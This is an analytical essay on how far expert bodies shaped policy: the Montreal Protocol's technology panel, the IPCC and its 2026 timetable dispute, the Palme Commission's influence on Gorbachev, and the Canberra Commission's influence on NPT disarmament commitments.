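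Companies do not normally lend their best engineers to people who are writing rules against them, but they did so here because the Protocol had already ordered a 50 per cent cut in CFCs. A company that cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent, for example, and soon had to halve its use, could search for another solvent alone or send an engineer to a group where competitors compared what they had tried. Members of the group had protection from antitrust law, learned where the market was going, and could together solve problems that even the largest companies could not solve alone.

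Engineers might recommend whatever their employers sell, so the organisers chose people with overlapping knowledge and conflicting interests. If a member exaggerated a product's merits, a competitor could recognise it. Makers of substitutes wanted a fast transition, while the companies that would have to pay for it did not. Parson reports that this arrangement worked less well when a judgement could decide whether a particular company succeeded or failed, because members then withheld information.

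In 1979 the Rand Corporation concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the maximum at 50 per cent. Ten years later the new panel judged that a cut of about 95 per cent was feasible by 2000. Parson says its estimates usually proved accurate or somewhat cautious. This is partly because the members helped make them come true, by solving problems during the assessment and then persuading others in their industries to switch.

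### Did scientists drive the agreement?

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gave most of the credit to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. Its members gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Haas thought their most important influence was on the United States and DuPont, whose decisions then changed the choices open to everyone else. DuPont's reversal in March 1988 fits this account well.

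UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* shows Molina, Rowland and NASA's Robert Watson as members of the community as Haas defined it, but also Richard Benedick of the State Department, who led the American negotiators. Including the chief negotiator is a problem because it makes the claim that the community influenced the American position partly true by definition. It is more informative to treat Benedick as a carrier of the community's ideas, and to ask what persuaded him and why his superiors let him act on it.

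Parson gives early assessments much less credit. The technology studies of 1979 strengthened the industry's case that cuts would be difficult and dangerous, and supporters of regulation lacked the technical knowledge to answer it. Parson attributes most of the reduction to the rapid tightening of controls after 1987, and considers the technology panel central to that tightening.

Haas mainly explains why states agreed to a treaty, and Parson mainly explains why the treaty went so much further than its negotiators had planned, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. They do disagree about what made advice effective. Haas credits shared beliefs and access to officials, whereas Parson describes experts who needed to share only a deadline, many of whom worked for competing firms. The evidence from the technology panel suggests that Parson is right about the later years. The panel could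 work as it did only because governments had already imposed a cut, so the treaty strengthened the advice at least as much as the other way around.

### The IPCC and the climate treaties

The WMO and UNEP founded the IPCC in 1988, and it has completed six full assessments. Governments and other organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts chooses among the nominees for their expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). The authors form three working groups, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (reducing emissions). They do not vote. Where they cannot agree, they describe the disagreement or state likelihood in fixed terms.

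Each group's report is thousands of pages long, so officials mostly read its "summary for policymakers". Government delegates approve this text line by line, and a sentence goes in only if no government keeps objecting to it. The report's authors attend the session and can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters.

This procedure makes it hard for a government to dismiss findings that its own delegates have accepted, but it also lets governments remove facts they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, for example, delegates took charts of emissions by country income group out of the mitigation summary because some feared the groupings would be used against them in treaty talks. Parson thinks the process suits atmospheric science, where the IPCC's work is prominent and of high quality. He thinks it has failed on mitigation, where few industry experts took part and large teams, mostly from universities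 and governments, wrote broad chapters of little practical use. The ozone panels, by contrast, wrote their first reports with little political oversight.

The IPCC published reports before each major climate treaty: the Framework Convention of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. This order is limited evidence that the reports led to the treaties, because governments were already thinking about a treaty when they founded the IPCC. They asked it to consider what a future climate convention might contain.

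There is better evidence that the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming influenced policy. The report found that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to keep warming near that level. Within days, the British government asked its statutory climate advisers whether to change its target of an 80 per cent cut. Britain made net zero by 2050 law in June 2019, and many other states have since adopted the same target year. Some campaigners had proposed similar dates earlier, but the report probably did much to make 2050 the standard one.

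Setting a target does not by itself reduce emissions, however, and emissions have risen. They might have risen even more without the IPCC, but nobody can say by how much. None of its assessments has led to cuts comparable to those in CFCs after 1988.

### The dispute over the next assessment

In October 2026, governments meeting in Addis Ababa failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a timetable for publishing the IPCC's seventh assessment, according to Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026). Under the Paris Agreement, states take stock of their collective progress every five years, and the second "global stocktake" ends at a summit in late 2028.

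Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports finished in time for the summit. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part, as Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. Opponents of climate policy would also benefit from delay, but the argument about participation has some substance. A delegate from Chad told Carbon Brief for its December *Q&A* (2026) that fewer than ten African countries could take part when the IPCC resumed the meeting online in December.

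*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that all four timetables discussed in Addis Ababa would have the physical science report ready by May 2028. The dispute is over the other two reports, which would appear between July and October 2028 on the fastest schedules and in April and July 2029 on the slowest. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even on the fastest schedule these two reports would be ready only for the political talks at the end.

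The disagreement has spread to the budget, because some governments rejected proposals they thought favoured one timetable. On 4 December 2026 governments agreed a partial budget for 2027, which the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". They postponed the decision on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Skea had said in April that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. By that reckoning, at least one report will miss the stocktake.

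On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to withdraw from the IPCC, the Framework Convention and 64 other organisations. A White House fact sheet said that many of them promoted "radical climate policies" and "global governance", according to JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026). The United States had provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions to the IPCC since 1988, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. The IPCC is using its reserves to cover the resulting gap of about $2 million a year in a budget of about $9 million. About 50 American scientists still work on the reports as authors and reviewers, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*.

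The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) does not list the ozone treaties. An administration hostile to international environmental bodies thus did not withdraw from the Montreal Protocol. American companies had replaced CFCs long before 2026, and they would have gained little from withdrawal.

### Why the results differ

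CFCs were a small part of the economy. Users could replace them with other chemicals or methods, and a consumer who bought a new refrigerator barely noticed the change. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and replacing them means rebuilding power stations, vehicles, furnaces and much else.

In 1979 experts did not think substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were cheap. They became cheap partly because the Protocol forced companies to look for them and the technology panel helped companies find them, so cheap substitutes do not fully explain the success on ozone. The cost of solar panels similarly fell by more than 80 per cent in the 2010s after governments subsidised them. Global emissions still rose, because cheap solar power replaces only some uses of fossil fuel and demand for energy kept growing.

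The number of producers also mattered. The United States made about 30 per cent of the world's CFCs in 1985, and DuPont was the largest of a few dozen producers worldwide. When Heckert changed his mind, a large part of the world's supply was set to disappear. No company or government could do the same for carbon dioxide. Coal, oil and gas come from thousands of companies, and several of the states that must agree to climate rules depend on selling them.

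The treaties also differ in what happens after a report. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties must review binding limits on a schedule and can tighten them by majority. Under the Paris Agreement, each state chooses its own target, and the stocktake can only encourage it to choose a stricter one. A state can therefore accept an IPCC finding in full and leave its target unchanged.

Poorer states had little reason to join the Protocol at first. It gave them ten extra years to comply, but they would still have had to buy substitutes, mostly from companies in rich countries. In London in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of switching. It began with $160 million over three years, with more to follow if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Switching from fossil fuels costs far more. Rich countries promised $100 billion a year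 in climate finance by 2020 and reached that figure two years late. That sum is not thought to cover the full cost.

Comparing hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) with carbon dioxide helps to separate these explanations from the quality of the science. HFCs replaced CFCs in many uses. They do little harm to ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. AAAS's *The Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion and Its Impacts on Environmental Policy* notes that the parties to the Montreal Protocol added HFCs to the treaty in 2016. States that would not accept binding cuts in carbon dioxide accepted them for HFCs, although the case against both gases rests on the same climate science. HFCs had few producers, and substitutes were available, with a fund to pay for them.

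Methyl bromide is an ozone-destroying pesticide that developed countries were due to give up by 2005 under the same treaty that had ended CFC production. Strawberry growers and other American farmers had no good substitute, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for about another ten years. The scientific case against methyl bromide was also strong, but giving it up cost more than giving up CFCs.

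The quality of the science therefore explains little of the difference between ozone and climate. Good science was still necessary. Without Molina and Rowland, nobody would have had a reason to restrict CFCs, and without later measurements governments would not have known that a 50 per cent cut was too small. But greenhouse gas emissions rose even though climate scientists also identified the right gases and warned of the danger early.

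In the ozone case, the reports had more effect on when states and companies acted than on whether they acted. If the Trends Panel had never reported, the parties would still have met in 1990 to review the controls, because the Protocol required it. By then they would have known that chlorine was causing the Antarctic hole. They would probably have tightened the cuts, but DuPont would likely have argued against a complete phase-out for longer.

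## The Palme Commission and Soviet nuclear policy

The Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues, usually called the Palme Commission, was a group of politicians and diplomats from both sides of the Cold War. It reported on nuclear and conventional weapons in June 1982. Its chairman was Olof Palme, then Sweden's opposition leader. Unlike the ozone and climate panels, the commission had no mandate from governments and no research to summarise. Palme and his colleagues set it up themselves in September 1980, with support from governments and other donors, because the superpowers had stopped negotiating.

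For nearly three years, the Palme Commission's work on nuclear weapons achieved almost nothing, as we would expect if Haas is right that experts have little influence close to high politics. Then Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow, adopted the commission's main idea and began to cut Soviet forces. Scholars still disagree about how much the idea contributed to the cuts.

### The commission and its report

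Palme admitted to the UN General Assembly in *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme* (1982) that the commission's 17 members "were not primarily experts in the disarmament field". Five had led states or governments, and five more had been cabinet ministers. Cyrus Vance had been American secretary of state until 1980, and David Owen had been British foreign secretary. Egon Bahr, a West German Social Democrat, had helped design his country's policy of reconciliation with the East. Other members included Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway and Olusegun Obasanjo of Nigeria. The Soviet member, Georgi Arbatov, ran a Moscow institute that studied the United States and belonged to the Communist Party's Central Committee. All the members sat in a personal capacity, though Arbatov could hardly have signed a text that his superiors found unacceptable.

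The report's main idea was common security, the claim that neither side can make itself safe by its own armament alone. If the Soviet Union added a hundred missiles to protect itself, American planners could not be sure that the missiles were defensive, so they would add a hundred too. Both countries would have spent money, and each would have more warheads aimed at it. Building defences would not solve the problem, because none could stop a large missile attack. Each country's survival therefore depends on its opponent's restraint, and an opponent that feels safe is less likely to strike first in a crisis.

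Much of this was already familiar from deterrence theory, and Bahr said he had derived the idea from mutual assured destruction. But the commission wanted to replace the threat of retaliation, which deterrence theorists wanted to keep stable. It asked both sides to stop seeking superiority and accept parity at much lower levels. Palme argued that accepting parity would commit them to negotiate, since only they could agree on what counts as parity. He also wanted arms talks to continue regardless of how either side behaved elsewhere.

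Common security differs from collective security, in which states promise to act together against an aggressor. The UN's French translators often confused the two in the text they circulated as the Palme Commission's *Sécurité collective* (1983).

The report called for large cuts in strategic weapons, a ban on nuclear tests, preservation of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and a Europe free of chemical weapons. Its best-known proposal was a zone in Central Europe without battlefield nuclear weapons, which are short-range rockets, artillery shells and mines for use against nearby troops. An advancing army could quickly overrun these weapons, so local commanders would press for permission to fire them early. The commission suggested removing them from a strip 150 km wide on each side of the border between the alliances, with some on-site inspections. It admitted that either side could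 bring warheads back in wartime, but thought the zone would still make early use less likely.

The commission made the zone conditional on an agreement giving both alliances equal conventional forces in Central Europe. NATO kept nuclear weapons near the border partly because it believed it had fewer troops and tanks. In a footnote, Arbatov called the zone hard to negotiate and of little military importance, and said he would rather cut or ban all tactical and medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe.

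### Why Western governments refused the zone

The British government praised the report but rejected its proposed nuclear-weapon-free zone. In November 1982 Lord Belstead, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that he valued the report's emphasis on verification and its opposition to unilateral disarmament. When another peer asked whether he agreed that the zone was one of the most interesting proposals, he replied "No, my Lords" (Hansard, 1982). He explained that an enemy could station nuclear weapons just outside the zone and aim them into it.

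Palme had become prime minister again that autumn, and on 8 December his government sent a note to members of both alliances proposing the zone. East Germany offered its entire territory but wanted a wider zone (*Reply by the Government of the German Democratic Republic*, 1983). Moscow proposed a width of about 500 to 600 km, which would have covered nearly all of both German states, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear-free zone outlined for Europe by Soviets*. West Germany refused. Chancellor Helmut Kohl told the East German leader that the Warsaw Pact had more than twice as many divisions, tanks and guns as NATO in the area covered by the Vienna force-reduction talks. He argued that removing NATO's battlefield weapons while that imbalance lasted would make a confrontation more likely (*Letter dated 16 February 1983 by the Chancellor of the Federal Republic*, Kohl, 1983).

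Kohl's objection applied more strongly to the Swedish note than to the report, because the report had asked for conventional parity as part of the same bargain and the note left that condition unclear. *Public Bahr story* (Brown, 1983), a hostile article in the *Spectator*, used documents published by a Swedish newspaper to show that Bahr had drafted the note's main passages. With a West German election approaching, Bahr had also asked whether Sweden would deliver the note before he spoke in a parliamentary debate. Palme accepted these facts but denied that he had been trying to help Bahr's party. Regardless of Palme's motive, the proposal Kohl received was close to an opposition policy.

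A clearer note would probably have failed too. In June 1989 the British government still opposed the zone and said that small, mobile weapons would be hard to verify and easy to bring back in a crisis (Hansard, 1989). In the autumn of 1991 George Bush and Gorbachev promised to withdraw ground-launched battlefield nuclear weapons, going further than the commission had asked. But a failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears about who controlled Soviet warheads, which explains the timing much better than the commission's 1982 report does.

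The rest of the programme was no more successful at first. The Soviet Union left the nuclear talks in Geneva in 1983, and both sides deployed new missiles in Europe.

### From Arbatov to Gorbachev

*Egon Bahr, (common security idea) 1994* (Spencer, 1994) is a telephone interview in which Bahr gives his account of how the idea of common security reached Gorbachev. Palme asked him in late 1980 to think about the rules of security in the nuclear age. Bahr wrote a paper, left it on his table for two months, found no mistake in it and gave it to Palme. The commission argued over the idea at length before accepting it unanimously.

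During one of the commission's meetings, Arbatov advised Bahr to watch a promising man named Gorbachev. Bahr asked what his job was, learned that he was responsible for agriculture, and decided to forget the name. Bahr met Gorbachev in about April 1985, a few weeks after Gorbachev became Soviet leader. Gorbachev explained common security as if it were his own idea. Arbatov later told Bahr that he had briefed Gorbachev after each commission meeting.

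Bahr's testimony is unusually direct, but he was speaking from memory nine years after the conversation with Gorbachev. He knew about the briefings only from Arbatov, and both men had reason to want the credit. The idea was also less new than Bahr suggested. Helmut Schmidt, Kohl's predecessor, had spoken of a "security partnership" between East and West in 1978, and the Social Democrats adopted the concept the next year.

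*Ideas do not float freely* (Risse-Kappen, 1994) makes the fullest academic case for the commission's influence. Thomas Risse-Kappen, a German political scientist who now publishes as Thomas Risse, used process tracing to study how Western ideas reached the Soviet government. He reprinted the article in *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations* (Risse, 2017), where he recalls entering peace research as an activist in a Catholic peace movement.

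In February 1986 Gorbachev told a Communist Party congress that security between the superpowers "can only be mutual". Risse considers the passage very close to the commission's report and to Bahr's writings. Gorbachev called his views "close or identical" to those of European Social Democrats, and he mentioned the Palme report in a conversation with Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor. He may have been flattering people whose support he wanted, but a Soviet leader did not need to name a Western source to argue for disarmament.

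Arbatov was one of Gorbachev's closest foreign-policy advisers in the early years. His institute's staff, including Mikhail Milstein, a retired general who had advised the commission, used the report to press their case with Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The report's publication in Moscow also gave Soviet readers Western estimates of the balance of conventional forces.

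The two accounts conflict over how clear Gorbachev's plans were when he came to power. According to Bahr, Arbatov said that Gorbachev had a clear foreign policy but only vague plans for reform at home. Risse finds that he had fairly clear ideas about domestic reform but no firm convictions on foreign policy. Gorbachev's party speech supports Risse, since it mixed the new language with conventional passages about class struggle. Arbatov's briefings may have made Gorbachev familiar with common security before 1985, but they probably did not give him a finished policy.

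### Which Soviet decisions match the report

| Soviet decision | What the commission proposed | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to nuclear tests, August 1985 | A treaty banning all tests | Earlier test-ban talks, and contacts between Soviet and American scientists |
| Party speech on mutual security, February 1986 | Common security | West European Social Democrats, who had the idea before the commission met |
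| Acceptance of a ban on medium-range missiles, 1986 | Very low numbers, preferably low enough to make new NATO missiles unnecessary | Schmidt's party in 1979, and later President Reagan's negotiating position |
| Unilateral troop cuts, December 1988 | Negotiated cuts to equal levels | The cost of the army, and European research on defensive forces |
| Acceptance of conventional parity in Europe, 1989 | The same | Western proposals in the negotiations |

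The speech is the closest match. The missile ban, which became a treaty in 1987, went further than the commission had asked and was closer to Arbatov's footnote, but Reagan had been demanding it for years. The troop cuts owed more to "non-offensive defence", the idea of arranging an army so that it can repel an invasion but not launch one. West European researchers had developed the idea, and Andrei Kokoshin, Arbatov's deputy, was one of its main Soviet supporters. He learned about it largely through Pugwash, a long-running series of conferences for scientists from both blocs.

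Scientists had their own route to the Soviet leadership. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, credits an international community of disarmament supporters with considerable influence on Soviet policy towards nuclear testing and missile defence. American scientists dealt mainly with Soviet colleagues such as Yevgeny Velikhov, who headed a nuclear research institute. Evangelista supports the view that foreign ideas influenced Soviet policy, but he also shows that many of them arrived without the commission's help. His support for Risse's argument is not fully independent, because the two had worked together for several years.

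Bahr also used his own meetings with Gorbachev to tell him that Western Europeans feared Soviet conventional superiority and that the Soviet Union could give it up without becoming less safe. By Bahr's account, he later told Henry Kissinger that Moscow might offer equal conventional forces, and Kissinger answered, "Impossible, unthinkable!"

### Imported ideas or economic decline?

Two American political scientists, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, made the best-known case against the importance of ideas in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s while the country paid for a huge military and supported poorer allies. It was falling behind in technology and had little part in the international production networks that benefited Western companies. On this account, Soviet leaders had to reduce their commitments and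 took up ideas that suited this.

Economic decline explains several things that the idea of common security cannot. The Soviet leaders of 1982 could have read the Palme report, but they did not act on it. Decline helps explain why the party wanted a reformer by 1985 and why many conservatives and generals accepted cuts they disliked. It also explains the appeal of reducing conventional forces, the expensive part of the military.

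Risse accepts that decline created a demand for new policies but denies that it determined which ones Gorbachev would choose. Gorbachev could have returned to the limited arms control of the 1970s, which would also have given him time for reform at home. Or he could have done as China's leaders did and introduced economic reforms without loosening political control. Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union before him, faced a similar economy and responded with more missiles.

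These comparisons are weaker than they look. Andropov and Chernenko were ill and together governed for less than two and a half years, which is little time to reverse a superpower's strategy. China was not paying to hold Eastern Europe or to match the American nuclear arsenal. A supporter of Brooks and Wohlforth could reasonably argue that the Soviet Union would have retreated under almost any healthy leader who stayed in office long enough.

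But the economic argument does not easily explain how Gorbachev retreated. A government that only wanted to save money could have cut its army quietly, or traded each division for a Western concession. Gorbachev made large cuts without waiting for a deal, agreed to give up more weapons than NATO did, and let foreign inspectors into Soviet bases. Medium-range missiles were cheap compared with tank armies, so banning them saved little. These choices make more sense if he believed that Western fear of Soviet forces endangered the Soviet Union. They also made his promises more credible abroad.

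Soviet decline probably explains why a leader of the late 1980s would retreat, and imported ideas help to explain why Gorbachev tried to reassure the West as he did so. The commission deserves only part of the credit for those ideas. Without it, Gorbachev would still have met Bahr and Brandt, and the German Social Democrats already held regular meetings with the Soviet Communist Party. The commission gave Arbatov repeated discussions with Western statesmen and a text that Vance and Owen had also signed. This probably made common security easier to defend in Moscow, and may have brought the idea to Gorbachev sooner.

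### Why a closed state moved quickly

Supporters of common security and arms control were also active in the United States and West Germany, but with different results. Risse attributes the difference to domestic structure, meaning a country's political institutions, the links between its government and society, and the values that most of its people take for granted. Advocates have to get their idea into the political system and then find allies strong enough to turn it into policy, which can be harder in systems that are easy to enter.

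A small group of leaders set policy in the Soviet Union, and ordinary citizens had almost no say. Foreign ideas had few ways to reach those leaders, and under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country until November 1982, contacts like Arbatov's had almost no effect on policy. But once the idea reached a leader who wanted it, its supporters did not need to win an election or a parliamentary vote. Gorbachev announced the new view of security within a year of taking office.

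American campaigners could easily find a sympathetic member of Congress, but they had to assemble a new majority for each proposal. In 1986 they persuaded the House of Representatives to vote for a one-year halt to nuclear tests, but the Reagan administration and its allies in Congress, including leading Democrats, defeated the measure. Common security remained a minority view in the United States. In West Germany, parties, churches and trade unions debated it for about ten years, until even Kohl was using similar language. He still did not accept the zone, but agreement on the principle helps to explain why West Germans welcomed Gorbachev's changes sooner than Americans did.

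Risse estimates that common security began to influence Soviet policy less than four years after the Palme report. The comparison with Germany may make the Soviet system look faster than it was, because German Social Democrats had been talking to Soviet officials since the 1970s. The speed of change after March 1985 is better evidence. But the argument still relies heavily on Gorbachev's openness, which Soviet institutions did not guarantee. If the general secretary had had no interest in Arbatov's briefings, the same centralised system would have kept the idea out.

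Evangelista found that supporters of disarmament had less success in getting their proposals carried out once the Soviet system opened up. After 1989 they could campaign more freely, without the leader's permission, but his approval was no longer enough to settle policy.

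## The Canberra Commission and its successors on nuclear disarmament

Australia sponsored the next major commission on nuclear weapons, the Canberra Commission, almost four years after the Soviet Union dissolved. In June 1995 France had announced that it would resume nuclear tests in the South Pacific, which infuriated Australians. On 24 October Prime Minister Paul Keating called the tests a symptom of a deeper problem and promised to assemble a group to suggest practical steps to a world without nuclear weapons, according to *A Call for an International Commission on WMD*, a 2002 speech by Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat who sat on the commission. The commission reported in August 1996.

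Two later commissions gave states much the same advice. Hans Blix, who had led UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, chaired one for Sweden that reported in 2006. Evans and Yoriko Kawaguchi, a former Japanese foreign minister, chaired the other for the Australian and Japanese governments, and it reported in December 2009.

The obvious place for states to take up this advice was the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and all members promise in Article VI to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and any one of them can block the final document by objecting.

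### What the commissioners argued

Evans, who was Keating's foreign minister, assembled the Canberra Commission, and he writes that he deliberately included people who had long doubted that abolition was possible or even desirable. Among its 17 members, General Lee Butler had been responsible for all American strategic nuclear forces until 1994, Lord Carver had headed the British armed forces, and Michel Rocard had been prime minister of France. They sat with campaigners such as Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had just won the Nobel Peace Prize. Butler left the commission an abolitionist, and Evans thinks nobody did more to keep policymakers' attention on its findings. But Butler had already left his command, so his change of mind did not alter American war plans.

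The Canberra Commission (1996) argued that as long as some states have nuclear weapons, others will want them. It also argued that if states keep the weapons forever, somebody will eventually use them, by accident or by decision, and that any use would be catastrophic. The commissioners thought that the only remaining military purpose of nuclear weapons was to deter other nuclear weapons, and that this purpose would disappear if nobody had any.

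The claim that nuclear weapons will eventually be used rests on small yearly risks adding up. At a hypothetical 1 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear explosion within a century would be about 63 per cent. A defender of deterrence can accept this and reply that abolition has risks too. A state that hid ten warheads would have great power over a disarmed world, and wars between large countries might become more likely. The commissioners answered that nuclear weapons had not prevented wars involving the major powers, and that inspectors could make cheating hard to hide, though they admitted that no inspection system gives certainty. The argument therefore depends on comparing the risks of keeping nuclear weapons with the risks of abolishing them, and nobody can measure either.

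India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did in 2006, but far fewer states have them today than analysts feared in the 1960s.

The commissioners wanted the five nuclear powers to commit themselves "unequivocally" to elimination and to take six steps at once:

- take nuclear forces off alert
- remove warheads from missiles and other delivery vehicles
- stop deploying non-strategic (shorter-range) weapons
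- end nuclear testing
- start talks on further cuts to American and Russian arsenals
- promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, or at all against states without them

Some members wanted a timetable for reaching zero, but the commission decided against one.

### How the report lost its sponsor

Keating's Labor Party lost the election of March 1996 while the commissioners were still at work. *The Canberra Commission On The Elimination Of Nuclear Weapons* (Evans, 2000) reports that John Howard's conservative government was nervous about how the United States would view parts of the report. Its foreign minister presented the report to the UN General Assembly that September without much fuss, and Australia did nothing further to promote it. Evans had been a minister in the losing government, so he had reason to criticize its successor, but Australia's later votes support his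 account. Australia, which had paid for the report, abstained in 1998 on a General Assembly resolution that drew on it.

Howard's government supported some arms control. When India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty at the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, Australia helped move the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it.

Other countries promoted the report. In 1996 Sweden and Brazil proposed that the Conference on Disarmament base its future work on it. The conference did not do so, but in June 1998 both countries issued a declaration on nuclear disarmament with Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Slovenia and South Africa. The group, which Slovenia soon left, became known as the New Agenda Coalition.

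The change of government may not have reduced the report's influence much. Australia relies on American nuclear protection, so even a sympathetic Labor government might have found it awkward to press the United States as hard as Ireland and South Africa did. But Canada, Japan and Germany also abstained in 1998, and an active Australia might have won over some of these American allies.

### From "unequivocally" to an "unequivocal undertaking"

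| Date | Document | What it asks or promises |
|---|---|---|
| August 1996 | Canberra report | The five should commit themselves "unequivocally" to elimination and start work at once |
| June 1998 | New Agenda declaration | The same, extended to India, Pakistan and Israel |
| April 2000 | New Agenda paper for the NPT conference | An "unequivocal undertaking" by the five to eliminate their arsenals, with faster negotiations in 2000–2005 |
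| 1 May 2000 | Joint statement by the five | An "unequivocal commitment" to the "ultimate goals" of nuclear and general disarmament |
| May 2000 | Final document of the NPT conference | An "unequivocal undertaking" by the five to eliminate their arsenals, with no dates |

The coalition certainly worked from the commission's report. Its declaration, which the UN circulated as *Towards a nuclear-weapon-free world* (1998), quotes the commission by name and also copies some of its wording without quotation marks. Both texts call on the nuclear powers to "start work immediately on the practical steps and negotiations required for its achievement", and both warn that a new nuclear state would jeopardise "the process of eliminating nuclear weapons". Two of the ambassadors who sent the declaration to the UN, Celso Amorim of Brazil and Nabil Elaraby of Egypt, had served on the commission.

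Much of the declaration came from other sources. The ministers cited the General Assembly's first resolution, from 1946, and the 1995 decision by NPT members to seek a ban on producing material for bombs. They also cited the International Court of Justice, which had found unanimously in July 1996 that states must pursue disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion. The court's finding gave them a legal argument that no commission could supply. The Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998 added urgency, but Bushe reported from Dublin that the core group had already been working on the plan for months. Because that work started so early, Evans is probably wrong that the Middle Powers Initiative, a campaign founded in March 1998, inspired the coalition.

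The report's main contribution was a middle position on how to disarm. The nuclear powers and their allies favoured disarming one step at a time, while the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wanted a comprehensive programme with deadlines. The Disarmament and Security Centre's *NATO and the New Agenda Coalition* describes the coalition's 1998 declaration as an attempt to bridge these approaches. The commission had called for a firm promise to disarm and practical steps, but set no deadline, and the coalition did the same. Evans later conceded that the commission had fudged the question of timing. Leaving out a date helped the coalition, because the nuclear powers would not have accepted one.

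The five nuclear-weapon states did not want to accept the promise either. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against the coalition's resolution in December 1998, which passed by 114 votes to 18 with 38 abstentions. At the 2000 conference, France organised a joint statement by the five that used the coalition's word "unequivocal" but kept "ultimate", which put disarmament off indefinitely. Rauf (2000), in *An Unequivocal Success*, calls this a "deft move" to undercut the coalition. The move failed, and Clive Pearson, a New Zealander who chaired the group drafting future commitments, put the coalition's wording into his text. The five asked the coalition for private talks.

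*An unequivocal landmark* (Roche, 2000) describes two concessions the coalition made to get its undertaking. It gave up the call for faster negotiations by 2005, and it agreed that the five nuclear-weapon states would take several of the steps only in a way that promotes international stability and leaves every state's security undiminished. Douglas Roche, a Canadian senator who chaired the Middle Powers Initiative, wondered whether this condition would give a nuclear power an excuse to refuse any step it disliked.

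The undertaking was one of thirteen "practical steps" in the final document. Others included bringing the test-ban treaty into force, banning production of bomb material, making cuts irreversible and improving verification. Dhanapala finds nearly all thirteen in the Canberra report and calls the parallels "striking". But he was a commissioner, and he had presided over the 1995 NPT conference, where members had already agreed on the test ban and the ban on bomb material. He accepts that the commission did not originate these ideas. One of the thirteen steps concerns an inspection scheme for surplus bomb material that the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency launched a month after the report came out.

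The final document was also weaker than the report on the most specific points. Roche notes that the document contains no promise against first use, no commitment to take weapons off alert and no binding assurance to states without nuclear weapons. It refers only to "concrete measures" to reduce the weapons' operational status.

Without the commission, the same countries would probably still have demanded a commitment to disarm, since they had the court's opinion and the promises of 1995. They might have asked for deadlines and got nothing, or settled for another reference to "ultimate" goals. The commission therefore deserves credit for the wording of the undertaking and, to a lesser extent, for the nuclear powers' acceptance of it. Their policies did not change as a result. The day after the conference, an American official told the *New York Times* that the undertaking was no significant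 shift for the United States, and George W. Bush's administration later repudiated the thirteen steps.

### Two more commissions and the 2010 conference

In his 2002 speech, Dhanapala called for a new commission to cover nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together. Sweden set one up under Blix, with Dhanapala as a member. It reported in 2006, a year after an NPT conference had failed and while Bush was still in office. Blix's commission repeated the Canberra argument and added new proposals, such as holding a world summit on disarmament and letting the Conference on Disarmament settle procedural matters without unanimity. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, found that governments had not begun to act on any of the new proposals. Evans says that policymakers saw the recommendations as an "anodyne wish-list".

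The Evans-Kawaguchi commission, formally the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, tried to avoid this by attaching dates. *Eliminating nuclear threats* (2010), the synopsis that Australia and Japan submitted to the 2010 NPT conference, proposed cutting the world's warheads from at least 23,000 to no more than 2,000 by 2025, with the United States and Russia keeping 500 each. Every nuclear-armed state would also promise by then not to use nuclear weapons first. The commissioners set no date for reaching zero. Some admirers of the Canberra report thought the new proposals were a watered-down version of it.

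The commission had supportive sponsors and a conference it hoped to influence. In the six months between the report and the conference, one of the commission's chairs visited about forty NPT members to argue for its recommendations. The commissioners wanted the conference to adopt a 20-point statement updating the thirteen steps, strengthen inspections, and have the UN secretary-general convene an early meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

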